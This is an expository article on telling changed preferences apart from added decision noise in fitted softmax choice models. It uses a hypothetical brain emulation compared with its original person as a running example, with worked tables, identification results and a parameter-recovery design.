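# Separating preference change from decision noise in fitted choice models

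## The question and the parts of a choice model

A fitted choice model is a statistical description of how someone chooses. An analyst writes a formula with a few unknown numbers, records many choices, and searches for the numbers that make those choices most probable. Economists and psychologists use these models to measure, for example, how much risk a person will bear or how much a person cares about somebody else's money. Some of the numbers describe what the person wants, and others describe how reliably the person acts on those wants. An analyst who confuses the two can mistake someone who chooses less reliably for someone with different values.

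The confusion would be a serious problem for a whole-brain emulation, a computer model of one particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. Suppose that before a brain scan, a person completes 100 trials, each a choice between two ways of dividing money with a stranger, and picks the more generous division in 73% of them. An emulation built from the scan later completes the same trials and picks the more generous division in 62%. These figures are hypothetical, since nobody has emulated a human brain. The person's choices make up the baseline session, and the emulation's choices make up the emulation session.

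The drop from 73% to 62% could mean that the emulation is less generous than the person was, but added randomness could also produce it. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would pick the generous division half of the time, so added randomness pulls the rate towards 50% even if generosity hasn't changed. If coin tosses decided a little under half of the emulation's trials and the person's old preferences decided the rest, the rate would be 62%. The same fault in the emulation of a stingy person, who chose generously in only 27% of trials, would raise the rate to 38% and look like a moral improvement. The gap could also be due to chance. With 100 independent trials in each session, the standard error of the difference is between six and seven percentage points, so a gap of 11 points is only suggestive.

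The raw percentage combines all of this, so the analyst needs a model with separate parameters for preference and for how reliably choices follow it.

### Options, utility and the choice rule

The model first represents each option as a short list of attributes. A division of money has two attributes, the chooser's payoff and the stranger's. A gamble's attributes are its possible prizes and their probabilities. The model can't account for anything missing from the list. If an emulation began to care whether the stranger deserved the money, its choices would therefore look erratic to an analyst who had recorded only dollar amounts.

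A utility function then turns each list into a single number, higher for options the chooser wants more. For the money divisions a very plain one will do:

U = (own payoff) + w × (stranger's payoff)

Here w is a preference parameter, a number in the utility function that describes what the chooser wants. A person with w = 0 is indifferent to the stranger, and a person with w = 0.5 values a dollar for the stranger as much as 50 cents for themselves. One trial might offer a selfish division that gives the chooser $10 and the stranger nothing, and a generous division that gives the chooser $6 and the stranger $10. For the person with w = 0.5, the selfish division has a utility of 10 and the generous one has a utility of 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 11. The difference, ΔU, is 1 in favour of the generous division.

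Risky choices need a different function. *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models* (Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp, 2022) uses a common one, which raises each prize x to a power, U(x) = x^α, and weights the resulting utilities by their probabilities. The exponent α is the preference parameter. When α is below 1, each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, which produces risk aversion; an α above 1 produces risk seeking. The paper's example is a choice between 50 for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing. Both are worth 50 on average, but with α = 0.8 the sure amount has a utility of about 22.9 and the gamble about 19.9, so this chooser is more likely to choose the sure amount.

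"Leans towards" is where the choice rule comes in. It converts a difference in utility into a probability of choosing. The usual rule for two options is the softmax, which economists know as the logit:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·ΔU))

P is the probability of choosing one option, ΔU is that option's utility minus the other's, and θ is the inverse temperature, which multiplies the utility difference. The name comes from physics, where a higher temperature means more disorder, so choices are less random when θ is high. P is 50% when θ·ΔU is 0, 62% when it is 0.5, 73% when it is 1 and 88% when it is 2. Negative values mirror these, so P is 27% at −1. Utility has no influence when θ is 0, and as θ grows very large the chooser almost always takes the better option, even if its advantage is small. The risk-averse chooser above takes the sure 50 in 57% of choices if θ is 0.1 and in 95% if θ is 1.

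Decision noise is variation in choice that the fitted utility function does not account for. The definition is deliberately broad and includes lapses of attention, arithmetic errors, passing moods, and the effects of any attributes the analyst left out. A larger θ indicates less decision noise, but θ is confounded with the scale of the utility function, which is the overall size of its fitted weights.

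The opening case now has a precise form. Suppose every trial were the $10 trial described above, and the person had w = 0.5 and θ = 1. Then θ·ΔU is 1 and the person chooses generously 73% of the time. There are two simple ways for the emulation to arrive at 62%:

| | Weight on the stranger (w) | Inverse temperature (θ) | ΔU | θ·ΔU | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, baseline session | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
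| Emulation, less generous | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Emulation, less reliable | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 62% |

In this trial, reducing the value placed on a stranger's dollar by a tenth has exactly the same effect on choice as halving the inverse temperature. Repeating the trial would give a more precise estimate of the 62% but would not show which change produced it. Distinguishing the two requires trials with other amounts of money.

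The formula also leaves open where in the chooser the randomness arises. Olschewski and colleagues describe two derivations of it. In one, utility itself varies from moment to moment, and the logit formula follows if that variation has an extreme-value distribution (a bell-like curve). In the other, utilities stay fixed and error enters only at the final step of choosing. How much the emulation cares about a stranger's welfare might fluctuate, or it might stay constant while the emulation translates it unreliably into action. Both derivations predict the same choices, so a fitted θ alone is not enough to locate a fault in the emulation's valuing or in its acting.

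### Why the model needs a noise term

Without θ, a choice model would predict that people always choose the option with the higher utility. It would give one fixed answer to each question (ties aside), so a single reversal on a repeated question would contradict it, whatever the utility function. People often reverse themselves. When experimenters gave participants the same pair of gambles twice, the participants chose the same gamble only about 75–85% of the time on average, a range that Olschewski and colleagues collected from four studies published between 1989 and 2012. They add that consistency probably depends on the choice situation, so the range is a first approximation. Measuring consistency this way doesn't require a utility function, only asking the same question twice.

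The softmax choice probability can be used to calculate how often people repeat their answers. If someone picks an option with probability P each time, independently, they give the same answer twice with probability P² + (1 − P)². For the 73% trial, this is 61%, so the person would contradict themselves on about four repeats in ten even if neither their preferences nor their reliability had changed. If we assume for simplicity that all the gambles are equally hard, the repeat rate of 75–85% corresponds to choosing the preferred gamble about 85–92% of the time. Real repeats are not quite independent, because people remember their earlier answers and like to stick to them, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

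A perfect emulation of a person, asked the same questions about risky choices, should still differ from the person's recorded answers about 15–25% of the time. The share of matching answers is therefore a poor measure of an emulation's accuracy unless the analyst knows how often the person matched their own earlier answers. If anything, 95% agreement would be suspicious, because the person could not match their own record that closely.

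Decision noise can also be informative in itself. Olschewski and colleagues cite studies in which people with greater cognitive ability made more consistent risky choices, and others in which time pressure or a second simultaneous task changed consistency. If those relationships also held in an emulation, a fall in θ would be a useful sign that some part of its decision process had deteriorated. They may not hold, because the studies concern people with biological brains, and an emulation could malfunction in ways that people do not.

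### What the comparison is for

The two diagnoses call for different responses. If an emulation still wants what the person wanted but chooses unreliably, as someone with a bad headache might, asking it an important question several times and taking the majority answer would help, because noise averages out. If its preferences have changed, repeated asking would only identify the new preference more reliably. Anyone deciding whether the emulation may revise the person's will, or consent on the person's behalf to further changes in its own code, would want to know which problem it has, as would the engineers deciding what to repair.

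*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) addresses the engineering side. Linssen and Koene are researchers at the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation. Every emulation involves compromises, because its builders must decide how finely to divide each neuron, how long each step of simulated time should last and how many bits to use for each number. Too long a time step, for instance, can make simulated neurons fire in artificial synchrony, and errors in tracing synapses could erase memories. Linssen and Koene propose to judge such compromises by fidelity, which they define as how closely the emulation's characteristics match those of the person whose scans it was made from. In practice, this means giving the person and the emulation the same battery of standardised tests and comparing their score profiles,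 and separately testing how the simulated neurons fire.

Most of the battery would be familiar to a clinical neuropsychologist:

- For memory, there are matching tasks with a delay and the N-back task, in which the subject says whether the current letter repeats the one N steps earlier.
- The Tower of London measures planning, and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how readily someone changes strategy when the feedback changes.
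- The Stroop test asks for the ink colour of a word that names a different colour.
- Mazes, mental rotation, peg boards, vocabulary and story retelling cover space, movement and language.
- Personalised tests probe the individual's own memories and professional skills.

Linssen and Koene insist that an emulation should match the original person's score on any of these. An emulation of a person with dyslexia should have dyslexia, and one that read fluently would have failed. The same applies to choice. If the person chose erratically, the emulation should be equally erratic, and a θ well above the baseline value is as much a departure from the original as a θ well below it. Engineers used to treating noise as something to remove may find this hard to stick to.

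The battery barely covers preferences. One sentence mentions tests of social cognition, theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think) and prosocial behaviour, but none of the named tests has the subject choose between gambles, between money now and money later, or between ways of dividing money with someone else. An emulation could match the person's memory, planning and language scores and still care half as much about other people. Linssen and Koene do expect needs, desires and goals to shift simply because being uploaded is such a radical change of existence, and they suggest running the first battery directly after the upload, before such shifts have had time to build up. A drop in w, the weight on the stranger, might therefore come from a copying error, or it might be how this particular person would have responded to losing a body. They also say that even a comprehensive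 battery is necessary but not sufficient for assessing fidelity. Their paper does not say which engineering compromises would change a preference parameter and which would only add noise, and nobody can currently find out.

### Where brain emulation stands

The most thorough recent survey, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by implementing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which may write convincingly in the diarist's voice but will probably make something up when asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions. Choice data are outputs, so a good imitation could reproduce the person's w and θ on the tested items without containing anything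 like the person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that behavioural validation alone cannot show that an emulation has the right neural mechanisms. They leave the preservation of personality outside their scope.

On their account, no one has mapped a human brain at the level of synapses. The largest piece of human tissue imaged at that resolution measures about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and its original release included 104 proofread cells out of roughly 16,000. Researchers have run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain, but mainly to show that computers can handle that scale. One such simulation, with 86 billion simplified neurons, took its connections from coarse brain imaging and ran at least 65 times slower than real time. After training, its predictions of how participants would rate emotional images correlated at 0.66 with the actual ratings.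 That is about as close as this line of work has come to modelling anything like a preference, and it is still far from modelling a person's willingness to give up $4 for a stranger.

Work on small animals is further along. A model of the whole fruit fly brain, built from its wiring diagram, got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. Even so, Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (December 2025) stated that no validated working model existed for any brain, including those of animals with a few hundred neurons. The 2026 release of a wiring diagram for the male fly's entire central nervous system prompted a series of online demonstrations in which virtual flies played video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined how they worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from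 sensation to movement, and a wiring diagram in any case omits the exact strength and delay of each synapse.

Human projects are taking a different route. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan, announced in November, to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. Under Zanichelli and colleagues' definitions, the result would be a simulation. A review summarised in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* reserves the term "digital twin brain" for a model of one individual that is kept up to date with new measurements. The review also describes complete synaptic mapping of a human brain as far beyond what is currently feasible or affordable.

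The evidence on separating preference change from decision noise therefore comes from people making choices in laboratories, simulated choosers whose true parameters the researcher set in advance, and a few AI systems to which researchers have fitted the same models. How far any of this evidence would apply to an emulation is an open question.

The analyst first specifies the attributes, the utility function and the choice rule, and works out whether choices could separate a change in w from a change in θ even in principle. The analyst then designs the trials and runs parameter recovery, which tests whether the fitting procedure recovers the known parameters of simulated choosers. These steps must happen before the scan. Mapping a brain at the level of synapses means fixing and slicing it after death, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, so a badly designed baseline session can never be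 run again. Once both sessions exist, the analyst fits them and compares the parameters, then checks whether each set of choices is consistent enough for any reasonable utility function to explain it. Response times then provide a second source of evidence about how the chooser reached each decision. Only after these steps can the analyst interpret the difference as altered motives, degraded cognition or some of both.

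## What choices can separate in principle

Trials with other amounts of money can separate the less generous emulation in the $10 trial from the less reliable one, but the softmax rule leaves one ambiguity that no number of trials can remove. To identify it, suppose for now that the analyst has unlimited trials and so knows every choice probability exactly.

### Why noise leaves the ratio of the weights alone

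Give each payoff its own weight, so that utility is w_own × (own payoff) + w_other × (stranger's payoff). The softmax rule is easiest to read in log-odds, the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P):

log-odds = θ·ΔU = (θ·w_own) × (change in own payoff) + (θ·w_other) × (change in stranger's payoff)

The likelihood is the probability of the whole record of choices. Each trial contributes a factor of P or 1 − P, and θ enters that factor only as a multiplier on a weight. The choices can therefore determine the products θ·w_own and θ·w_other, but not θ, w_own and w_other separately. Analysts often say they have set θ to 1. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, point out that this is another way of saying that only the product is estimated.

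The utility function in the previous section set the weight on own money to 1, so utility is measured in dollars for oneself. The weight on the stranger is then the second product divided by the first, which cancels θ. A change in noise rescales every product by the same factor, so a change in their ratio reflects a change of taste.

Two items are enough to show the difference. In both, the chooser can give up $2 to benefit the stranger, who gains $6 in item 1 and $2 in item 2.

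| | θ | Weight on the stranger | Accepts item 1 | Accepts item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, baseline session | 1.0 | 0.500 | 73% (ΔU = 1) | 27% (ΔU = −1) |
| Emulation, noisier | 0.5 | 0.500 | 62% | 38% |
| Emulation, less generous | 1.0 | 0.417 | 62% | 24% |

Halving θ moves both acceptance rates towards one half, while cutting the stranger's weight by a sixth lowers both. The two emulations each accept item 1 62% of the time, so choices on that item alone can't distinguish them, but choices on item 2 can.

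The analyst can also recover the ratio of w_other to w_own from the rates. The items differ only in the stranger's extra $4, so the gap between their log-odds is four times θ·w_other. For the noisier emulation, the log-odds are 0.5 and −0.5, so θ·w_other is 0.25. Item 2 then gives θ·w_own as 0.5, and the ratio is still one half. For the less generous emulation, the log-odds are 0.5 and −1.17, so θ·w_other is 0.417 and θ·w_own is 1, and the ratio has fallen to 0.417.

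This works because the items offer different exchange rates. The stranger gains $3 for each dollar given up in item 1 and $1 in item 2. If item 2 had asked for a sacrifice of $4 for a gain of $12, its rate would have matched item 1's. Its log-odds would then have been exactly double those of item 1 whatever the weights were, so it would have added no new constraint on them.

### Caring less about everything

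Now suppose the emulation cares half as much as the person did about both its own money and the stranger's, so its weights are 0.5 and 0.25. With θ still at 1, ΔU is 0.5 in item 1 and −0.5 in item 2, so it accepts them 62% and 38% of the time. The noisier emulation accepted them at the same rates, and the two would match on any other item as well. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, also state that no choice data from consumers can distinguish a larger random error from a proportional shrinking of all the utility weights.

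One reply is that caring half as much about everything may mean nothing beyond choosing less consistently, because utility has no natural unit. This view seems fine for predicting what people will buy, but it is less satisfying for an emulation, where a general loss of interest and a fault in selecting actions would presumably be different problems needing different repairs.

The missing unit also limits what the analyst can say when the ratio does change. Suppose the emulation's interest in its own money halves and its concern for the stranger stays the same, so that both weights are 0.5. A model that fixes the own-money weight at 1 will report w = 1 and θ = 0.5. The emulation then appears twice as generous and half as reliable, although its concern for the stranger has not changed. The data support a statement about rates of exchange: the emulation will give up a dollar if the stranger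 gets at least a dollar, whereas the person would have wanted the stranger to get at least two. Van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, recommend keeping such units in mind, as drivers do when they quote fuel consumption in litres per kilometre.

Hess and Rose suggest a few ways to separate preference from scale. An analyst can tie the scale to something observed about the chooser or the setting, or add a second kind of measurement alongside the choices. A utility function that is non-linear in its parameters also helps, because an exponent on money changes the shape of utility as well as its size. On real gambles the exponent and θ still trade off closely, a problem to address in the design of the trials. Even with a non-linear utility function, a multiplier on the whole function cannot be separated from θ.

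### The same problem in learning

Many experiments have people learn by trial and error which of two options pays better. The standard model keeps a running value V for each option and updates it after each reward r:

new V = old V + η × (γ·r − old V)

The learning rate η sets how fast V changes, and the reward sensitivity γ sets how much a unit of reward matters to the learner. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward the learner received and what it expected. A softmax with inverse temperature θ converts the values into choice probabilities.

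If the values start at zero, doubling γ doubles every later V. Since θ multiplies V, choice depends on θ and γ only through their product. For example, if the first reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, then V is 0.2 when γ = 2 and θ = 1, and 0.1 when γ = 1 and θ = 2, but θ·V is 0.2 in both cases. Van Maanen and Miletić show that an analyst must fix one of the two parameters to estimate the other, and that the learning rate is identifiable either way. (They describe the estimable quantity as the ratio of θ to γ, but their learning rule gives the product.) With two kinds of reward, such as money and juice, the analyst could at least recover the ratio of the sensitivities to them.

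*Interpretation of individual differences in computational neuroscience using a latent input approach* confirms this by simulation. Its learners differed in reward sensitivity, but the fitted model wrongly assumed that they did not, so the differences appeared in the estimated inverse temperature. Comparing model fit could not expose the mistake, because the rival models predict identical choices. Inside the learner, however, reward sensitivity changes the size of the prediction errors and inverse temperature doesn't. An engineer could inspect an emulation's simulated neurons directly, but a weak prediction-error signal could reflect either low reward sensitivity or a brain that represents errors of ordinary size more faintly. The paper also suggests measuring reward sensitivity separately, for example with a questionnaire, or looking at response times.

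Researchers give the same parameter different names. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* uses an ordinary softmax multiplier and labels it "value sensitivity". *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* fits one family of models with an inverse temperature and another with a reinforcement sensitivity. *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues, 2013) uses a reward sensitivity and no temperature. It refitted 392 sessions of a task in which people judged whether a cartoon mouth was long or short, and correct answers for one length earned money more often. People who reported less capacity for pleasure had lower fitted reward sensitivity, but their learning rates showed no such link.

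The same result could also mean that these people chose more randomly. Huys and colleagues' model could partly distinguish these explanations because it also has a weight for following the task instructions. A general rise in noise should shrink both weights together, so a fall in reward sensitivity relative to the instruction weight would be hard to attribute to noise. However, they tested reward sensitivity against learning rate instead.

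### Where the randomness enters

All of this assumes that the randomness is noise added to utility, as in the softmax rule. Randomness could enter in at least two other ways. The chooser may tremble, ignoring their preferences and answering at random on some fraction of trials. Or the preference parameter may fluctuate, so that someone is more generous on one trial than on the next. A momentary change in w shifts the values of all the options in a trial together, whereas the logit formula follows from adding an independent shock to each option's utility.

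The choice of rule affects the estimated preference as well as the estimated noise. The table below shows all three rules fitted to the rates from the two-item example. As before, w is measured against a weight of 1 on own money. In the last column, w varies from trial to trial, following a bell-shaped logistic distribution around a centre.

| Rates on items 1 and 2 | Noise added to utility | Trembles | Noise in w |
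|---|---|---|---|
| 73%, 27% | w = 0.50, θ = 1 | w anywhere from 0.33 to 1, 54% of answers random | centre 0.67, spread 0.33 |
| 62%, 38% | w = 0.50, θ = 0.5 | w anywhere from 0.33 to 1, 76% of answers random | centre 0.67, spread 0.67 |
| 62%, 24% | w = 0.42, θ = 1 | no fit | centre 0.53, spread 0.40 |

Under all three rules, the second row is a noisier version of the first, but the rules imply different initial levels of generosity. Under softmax, the third row reflects only a change of taste. With noise in w, it reflects a change of taste plus some extra variability. A tremble model can't produce the third row, because random answers pull the two items towards one half by equal amounts.

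A third item, in which the chooser can give up $2 so that the stranger gains $20, would help distinguish between the rules. Hardly anyone with w near 0.5 should refuse. With the baseline parameters, softmax predicts acceptance in more than 99.9% of trials, noise in w predicts 85%, and trembles predict 73%.

With gambles, the corresponding test is a pair in which one option is plainly better whatever the chooser's attitude to risk. According to Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, people make a few mistakes on such pairs. Fluctuating preferences alone predict none, while response noise alone (their term for noise added after the chooser has valued the options) predicts far more than people make. Bhatia and Loomes conclude that a good model of risky choice needs both fluctuating preferences and response noise.

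Apesteguia and Ballester (2020), in *Separating predicted randomness from residual behavior*, compared the models on 87 people's choices between pairs of lotteries. They calculated the largest share of the data that each model could account for. This was 0.51 for a model with no randomness, 0.68 for trembles, 0.74 for softmax and 0.78 for varying preferences. They pooled everyone's choices, though, so part of what the last model captured must be differences between people's preferences. The ranking could easily change for one person answering repeatedly.

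Getting the rule wrong can reverse a conclusion. Bhatia and Loomes consider a choice between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing, using the power utility x^α from the previous section. Their chooser has α = 0.9 on average, which is mildly risk-averse, but α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 from trial to trial. On 60% of trials α is below 1 and the chooser prefers the sure $5. With θ = 1, the chooser still takes the gamble 53% of the time, because the utility differences tend to be larger when the chooser prefers the gamble. At α = 1.4 the gamble's expected utility is higher by 3.0 and the chooser takes it 95% of the time, whereas at α = 0.4 it is lower by only 0.65 and the chooser still takes it 34% of the time.

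They also simulated choosers like this and fitted a model with a fixed α. It made very risk-averse choosers appear less averse than they were, and it made risk-neutral and some mildly risk-seeking choosers appear risk-averse. A model that allowed α to vary gave estimates close to the true values.

The comparison of two people also applies to two sessions. Suppose the person had a steady α of 0.95 and took the gamble 47% of the time, while the emulation's α averages 0.9 but fluctuates as above, so that it takes the gamble 53% of the time. The emulation is on average more risk-averse than the person was, and its preferences are less stable, but the raw rates alone would look like a new taste for risk.

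Choices about dividing money are somewhat safer, because ΔU is linear in w and symmetric fluctuations in w can't change which option the majority chooses. They still distort the fit. If the emulation's w alternates at random between 0.2 and 0.8, with an average of 0.5, and θ stays at 1, the emulation will accept item 1 63% of the time and item 2 28% of the time. An analyst who fits the ordinary softmax to those rates gets w = 0.44 and θ = 0.82, and would wrongly report a loss of generosity. This happens because w multiplies $6 in the first item and only $2 in the second, so the fluctuation affects the first item more.

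### Risk aversion that looks like noise

Choices between risky options raise a further difficulty, even when noise enters exactly where the softmax rule puts it. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015 working paper, published 2018) considers a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. It uses a common utility function, x^(1−ω) / (1−ω), in which a higher ω means more risk aversion. Anyone with ω above 0.19 prefers the sure $5. Under the softmax rule, the probability of choosing the gamble falls until ω reaches about 0.75 and then rises back towards 50%, although one would expect it to keep falling as risk aversion increases.

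With θ = 1, a chooser with ω = 0.75 takes the gamble 22% of the time, while choosers with ω = 0.32 and ω = 2 both take it 33% of the time. An observed rate of 33% is thus compatible with either mild or strong risk aversion. This happens because the differences in utility shrink as ω grows. At ω = 2 the utilities of $1, $5 and $60 are −1, −0.2 and about −0.02, and at higher values the differences are smaller still. Since θ multiplies those differences, a very cautious chooser looks almost indifferent. If an emulation became much more cautious than the person was, its choices on this pair could move towards 50% and be mistaken for decision noise.

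Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens, beyond some level of risk aversion, for every pair in which one gamble is riskier than the other and neither is better outright. In practice, the error is moderate. In experimental data from 253 people, the estimate of average risk aversion was 0.66 under the standard model and 0.75 under a model with the noise in ω, which never has the problem. Among the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. For preferences about delay, they were 0.27 and 0.26, so the problem made almost no difference there. The problem doesn't arise in the money-division model, where ΔU always rises with w as long as the stranger gains.

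Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, keeps the noise on utility but divides the utility difference between two gambles by the difference in utility between the best and worst prizes in that pair. He calls this contextual utility. The idea comes from experiments on hearing, in which people confuse the same two tones more often when the full set of tones covers a wider range. In the $60 example, the gamble's disadvantage as a share of the range is 0.03 at ω = 0.32, 0.18 at ω = 0.75 and 0.71 at ω = 2. A more cautious chooser now always gambles less often. Apesteguia and Ballester object that the remedy fails when a pair involves more than three possible prizes.

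Contextual scaling also offers a way around the apathy problem. Halving every utility also halves the range, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Under this rule, a chooser who cared half as much about everything would behave exactly as before, so any general loss of consistency has to count as noise. This result depends on the assumption that choosers perceive value relative to the range, and the choices themselves can't confirm that an emulation does.

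Wilcox fitted the ordinary model separately to each of 53 people who had made 500 lottery choices. Those with higher risk aversion also had higher precision (his name for θ), just enough to offset the compression for prizes between £0 and £150. He calculated that if the same people then chose among prizes of £100, £150 and £200, the offset would no longer be enough, and more risk-averse people could again appear more willing to gamble. If an emulation session used new stakes, the change in prizes could therefore be mistaken for a change in preference.

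Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, argue that the criticism of the standard models has gone too far. An extremely cautious person looks almost entirely at the worst outcome, so if two gambles share the same worst outcome, that person is close to indifferent and a choice rate near 50% is correct. In such cases they attribute the result to the pair of gambles, not to a flaw in the model. They accept the criticism in the $60 example, where the worst outcomes differ ($1 and $5). They also refitted the experimental data that Apesteguia and Ballester had used. When they forced everyone to share one noise level, the estimates of risk aversion fell in a narrow range. When they let noise differ between people, most of the estimates agreed with those from better-behaved models. An analyst with two sessions should likewise let θ differ between them,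 because if θ is forced to be equal, part of any change in noise will appear as a change in risk aversion.

### Many people once, or one person twice

Market researchers and transport planners face the scale problem in a different form. They usually have too few choices from each person to fit people separately, so they estimate how the weights are distributed across the population. Fiebig and colleagues examined how much of the variation between people was variation in scale, with some people choosing more randomly than others. They built a model in which each person has individual tastes and an individual multiplier on all the weights, and fitted it to ten data sets covering choices such as medical tests, mobile phones and pizza deliveries. In all ten, a model with varying scale did better than the usual model on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. It better described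 people who chose almost at random and people who decided nearly everything on one attribute.

Hess and Rose accept that people differ in scale but deny that a model with random scale and random taste weights can measure it. Multiplying a random weight by a random scale gives another random weight with a more flexible distribution, and that flexibility alone could explain the better fit. They show this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 Danish travellers between faster and cheaper routes. With the usual bell-shaped distributions, adding a random scale improved the log-likelihood by about 300 points, which would normally be taken as evidence that scale varies. They then used lognormal distributions, which stay lognormal when multiplied together. One model had widely varying scale and independent tastes for time and money, while the other had constant scale and correlated tastes. The two models describe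 the travellers in opposite ways but fit equally well with five parameters each, with log-likelihoods of −9,326.45 and −9,326.70.

Hess and Rose seem to be right about identification, and Fiebig and colleagues themselves concede the underlying equivalence. The better fit in ten data sets is real evidence about the shape of the distribution, but it can't show that scale is what varies.

The problem is easier when one person is measured twice. With enough trials, each session yields its own fitted weights, so the analyst doesn't have to guess at a distribution. Fiebig and colleagues mention this kind of individual fitting as a way around the problem, but say it needs a lot of data per person and efficiently designed choices. Hess and Rose say their criticism doesn't apply to models that link scale to something observed, and here the analyst can link it to the session, which is known for every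 choice.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, study the matching theoretical case, a softmax chooser whose utility function stays fixed while the noise varies with conditions such as the time allowed. They prove that choices can contradict this model and, if they don't, can reveal its parameters. If the chooser has no built-in bias towards particular options, the log-odds of every item must change by the same factor from one condition to the other. In the two-item example, the noisier emulation meets this requirement because both its log-odds halve. The less generous one fails because one of its log-odds halves while the other grows by a sixth. A later section turns this requirement into a statistical test of equal weights.

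If the emulation session passes, the analyst can say that the emulation trades its own money against the stranger's at the person's old rate, but not whether it has become noisier or cares less about both. If the session fails, the rate may have changed, or the softmax rule may not describe the noise. The session would also fail if w fluctuated from trial to trial, because the model would then be fitted to a mixture of preferences, as if the choices came from several people. A utility function of the wrong form would also cause a failure, because the fit would treat real preferences as noise.

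## Designing the choices and testing parameter recovery

Nobody can repeat the baseline session after the scan, so it has to work the first time. The emulation can't fill gaps in the data, because the analyst doesn't yet know whether it answers as the person would have. The analyst therefore uses parameter recovery to test the planned trials on simulated choosers beforehand.

### The recovery procedure

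For a session of money divisions, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Pick plausible true values, such as w = 0.5 and θ = 1, from a pilot session with the same person or from studies of similar people. Repeat the later steps with other values, because a design that works for a generous chooser may fail for a selfish one.
2. Simulate a session. On each trial, calculate the softmax probability and draw a random number to decide which option the simulated chooser takes.
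3. Refit the model to the simulated choices, using the software and settings planned for the real data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. Report the bias (the average of estimate minus truth), the average absolute error, and the correlation between the errors in the two parameters. Bias alone can look reassuring because errors in opposite directions cancel. A strong correlation means that the fit is trading one parameter against the other.
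5. Simulate pairs of sessions, some in which nothing changes, some in which only w changes and some in which only θ changes. Apply the test planned for the real comparison to each pair, and count how often it picks out the wrong parameter or misses the change.

Most published recovery studies stop at step 4, because their authors wanted to measure one person once. An emulation needs step 5 as well.

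Using the same program throughout makes the simulated task less likely to differ from the real one. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) describes a core routine that can present the task to participants, simulate data and calculate the probability of the observed choices. The same routine could later run the emulation session.

The two-item session from the previous section shows how much the amounts of money matter. With so few items, standard large-sample formulas can replace simulation. Suppose the person and the emulation each answer both items 50 times, and the analyst tests for a change at the 5% level. The person has w = 0.5 and θ = 1.

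| Items | Standard error of w | Standard error of θ | Chance of detecting a halved θ | Chance of detecting a w lower by a sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up $2 so the stranger gains $6; give up $2 so the stranger gains $2 | 0.056 | 0.25 | 31% | 20% |
| Give up $5 so the stranger gains $14; give up $7 so the stranger gains $10 | 0.026 | 0.16 | 73% | 71% |

With the original amounts, an analyst would usually miss either change. The new amounts more than double the chance of detecting each change without adding trials. In both designs, the analyst would report a change in the unchanged parameter about 5% of the time, which is the test's false-alarm rate.

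The new items do better for two reasons. First, a choice is most informative about w when the stranger's stake is large, because a small change in w then changes the utility difference a lot. Second, a choice is most informative about θ when the person takes the preferred option about 92% of the time, and the rate is 88% on the new items, against 73% on the old ones. Near indifference, the choice is close to random whatever θ is, and when one option is far better, almost everyone takes it. This assumes that θ stays the same as the stakes rise. If noise grows in proportion to the stakes, as in Wilcox's contextual utility, much of the improvement disappears.

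### When different preferences predict the same choices

Two sets of parameter values may predict different choices in theory and still be impossible to tell apart in practice, because their predictions on the items actually used are nearly identical. This is empirical underidentification. Olschewski and colleagues demonstrate it with two pairs of gambles from a set that researchers have often used:

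| | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 37% chance of 18, otherwise 41 | 2% chance of 8, otherwise 56 |
| Pair 2 | 76% chance of 27, otherwise 47 | 12% chance of 29, otherwise 45 |

A risk-averse chooser with α = 0.8 and θ = 0.12 takes the second gamble 74% of the time in pair 1 and 63% of the time in pair 2. A risk-seeking chooser with α = 1.2 and θ = 0.0188 takes it at the same rates, to the nearest percentage point.

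For the cautious chooser (α = 0.8), the second gamble's utility is higher than the first's by 8.6 in pair 1 and 4.4 in pair 2. For the risk-seeking chooser (α = 1.2), the differences are 57 and 28. A smaller θ can offset their larger overall size, so only the ratio between the two differences can distinguish the choosers. That ratio is 1.9 for the cautious chooser and 2.1 for the risk-seeking one, so telling them apart from these pairs alone would take tens of thousands of repeats.

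In both pairs, the second gamble has a much higher average payoff and a higher utility at any plausible α. Under the model, anyone who takes the first gamble has made an error, so the choices mostly measure noise rather than attitudes to risk.

### Gambles that force a switch

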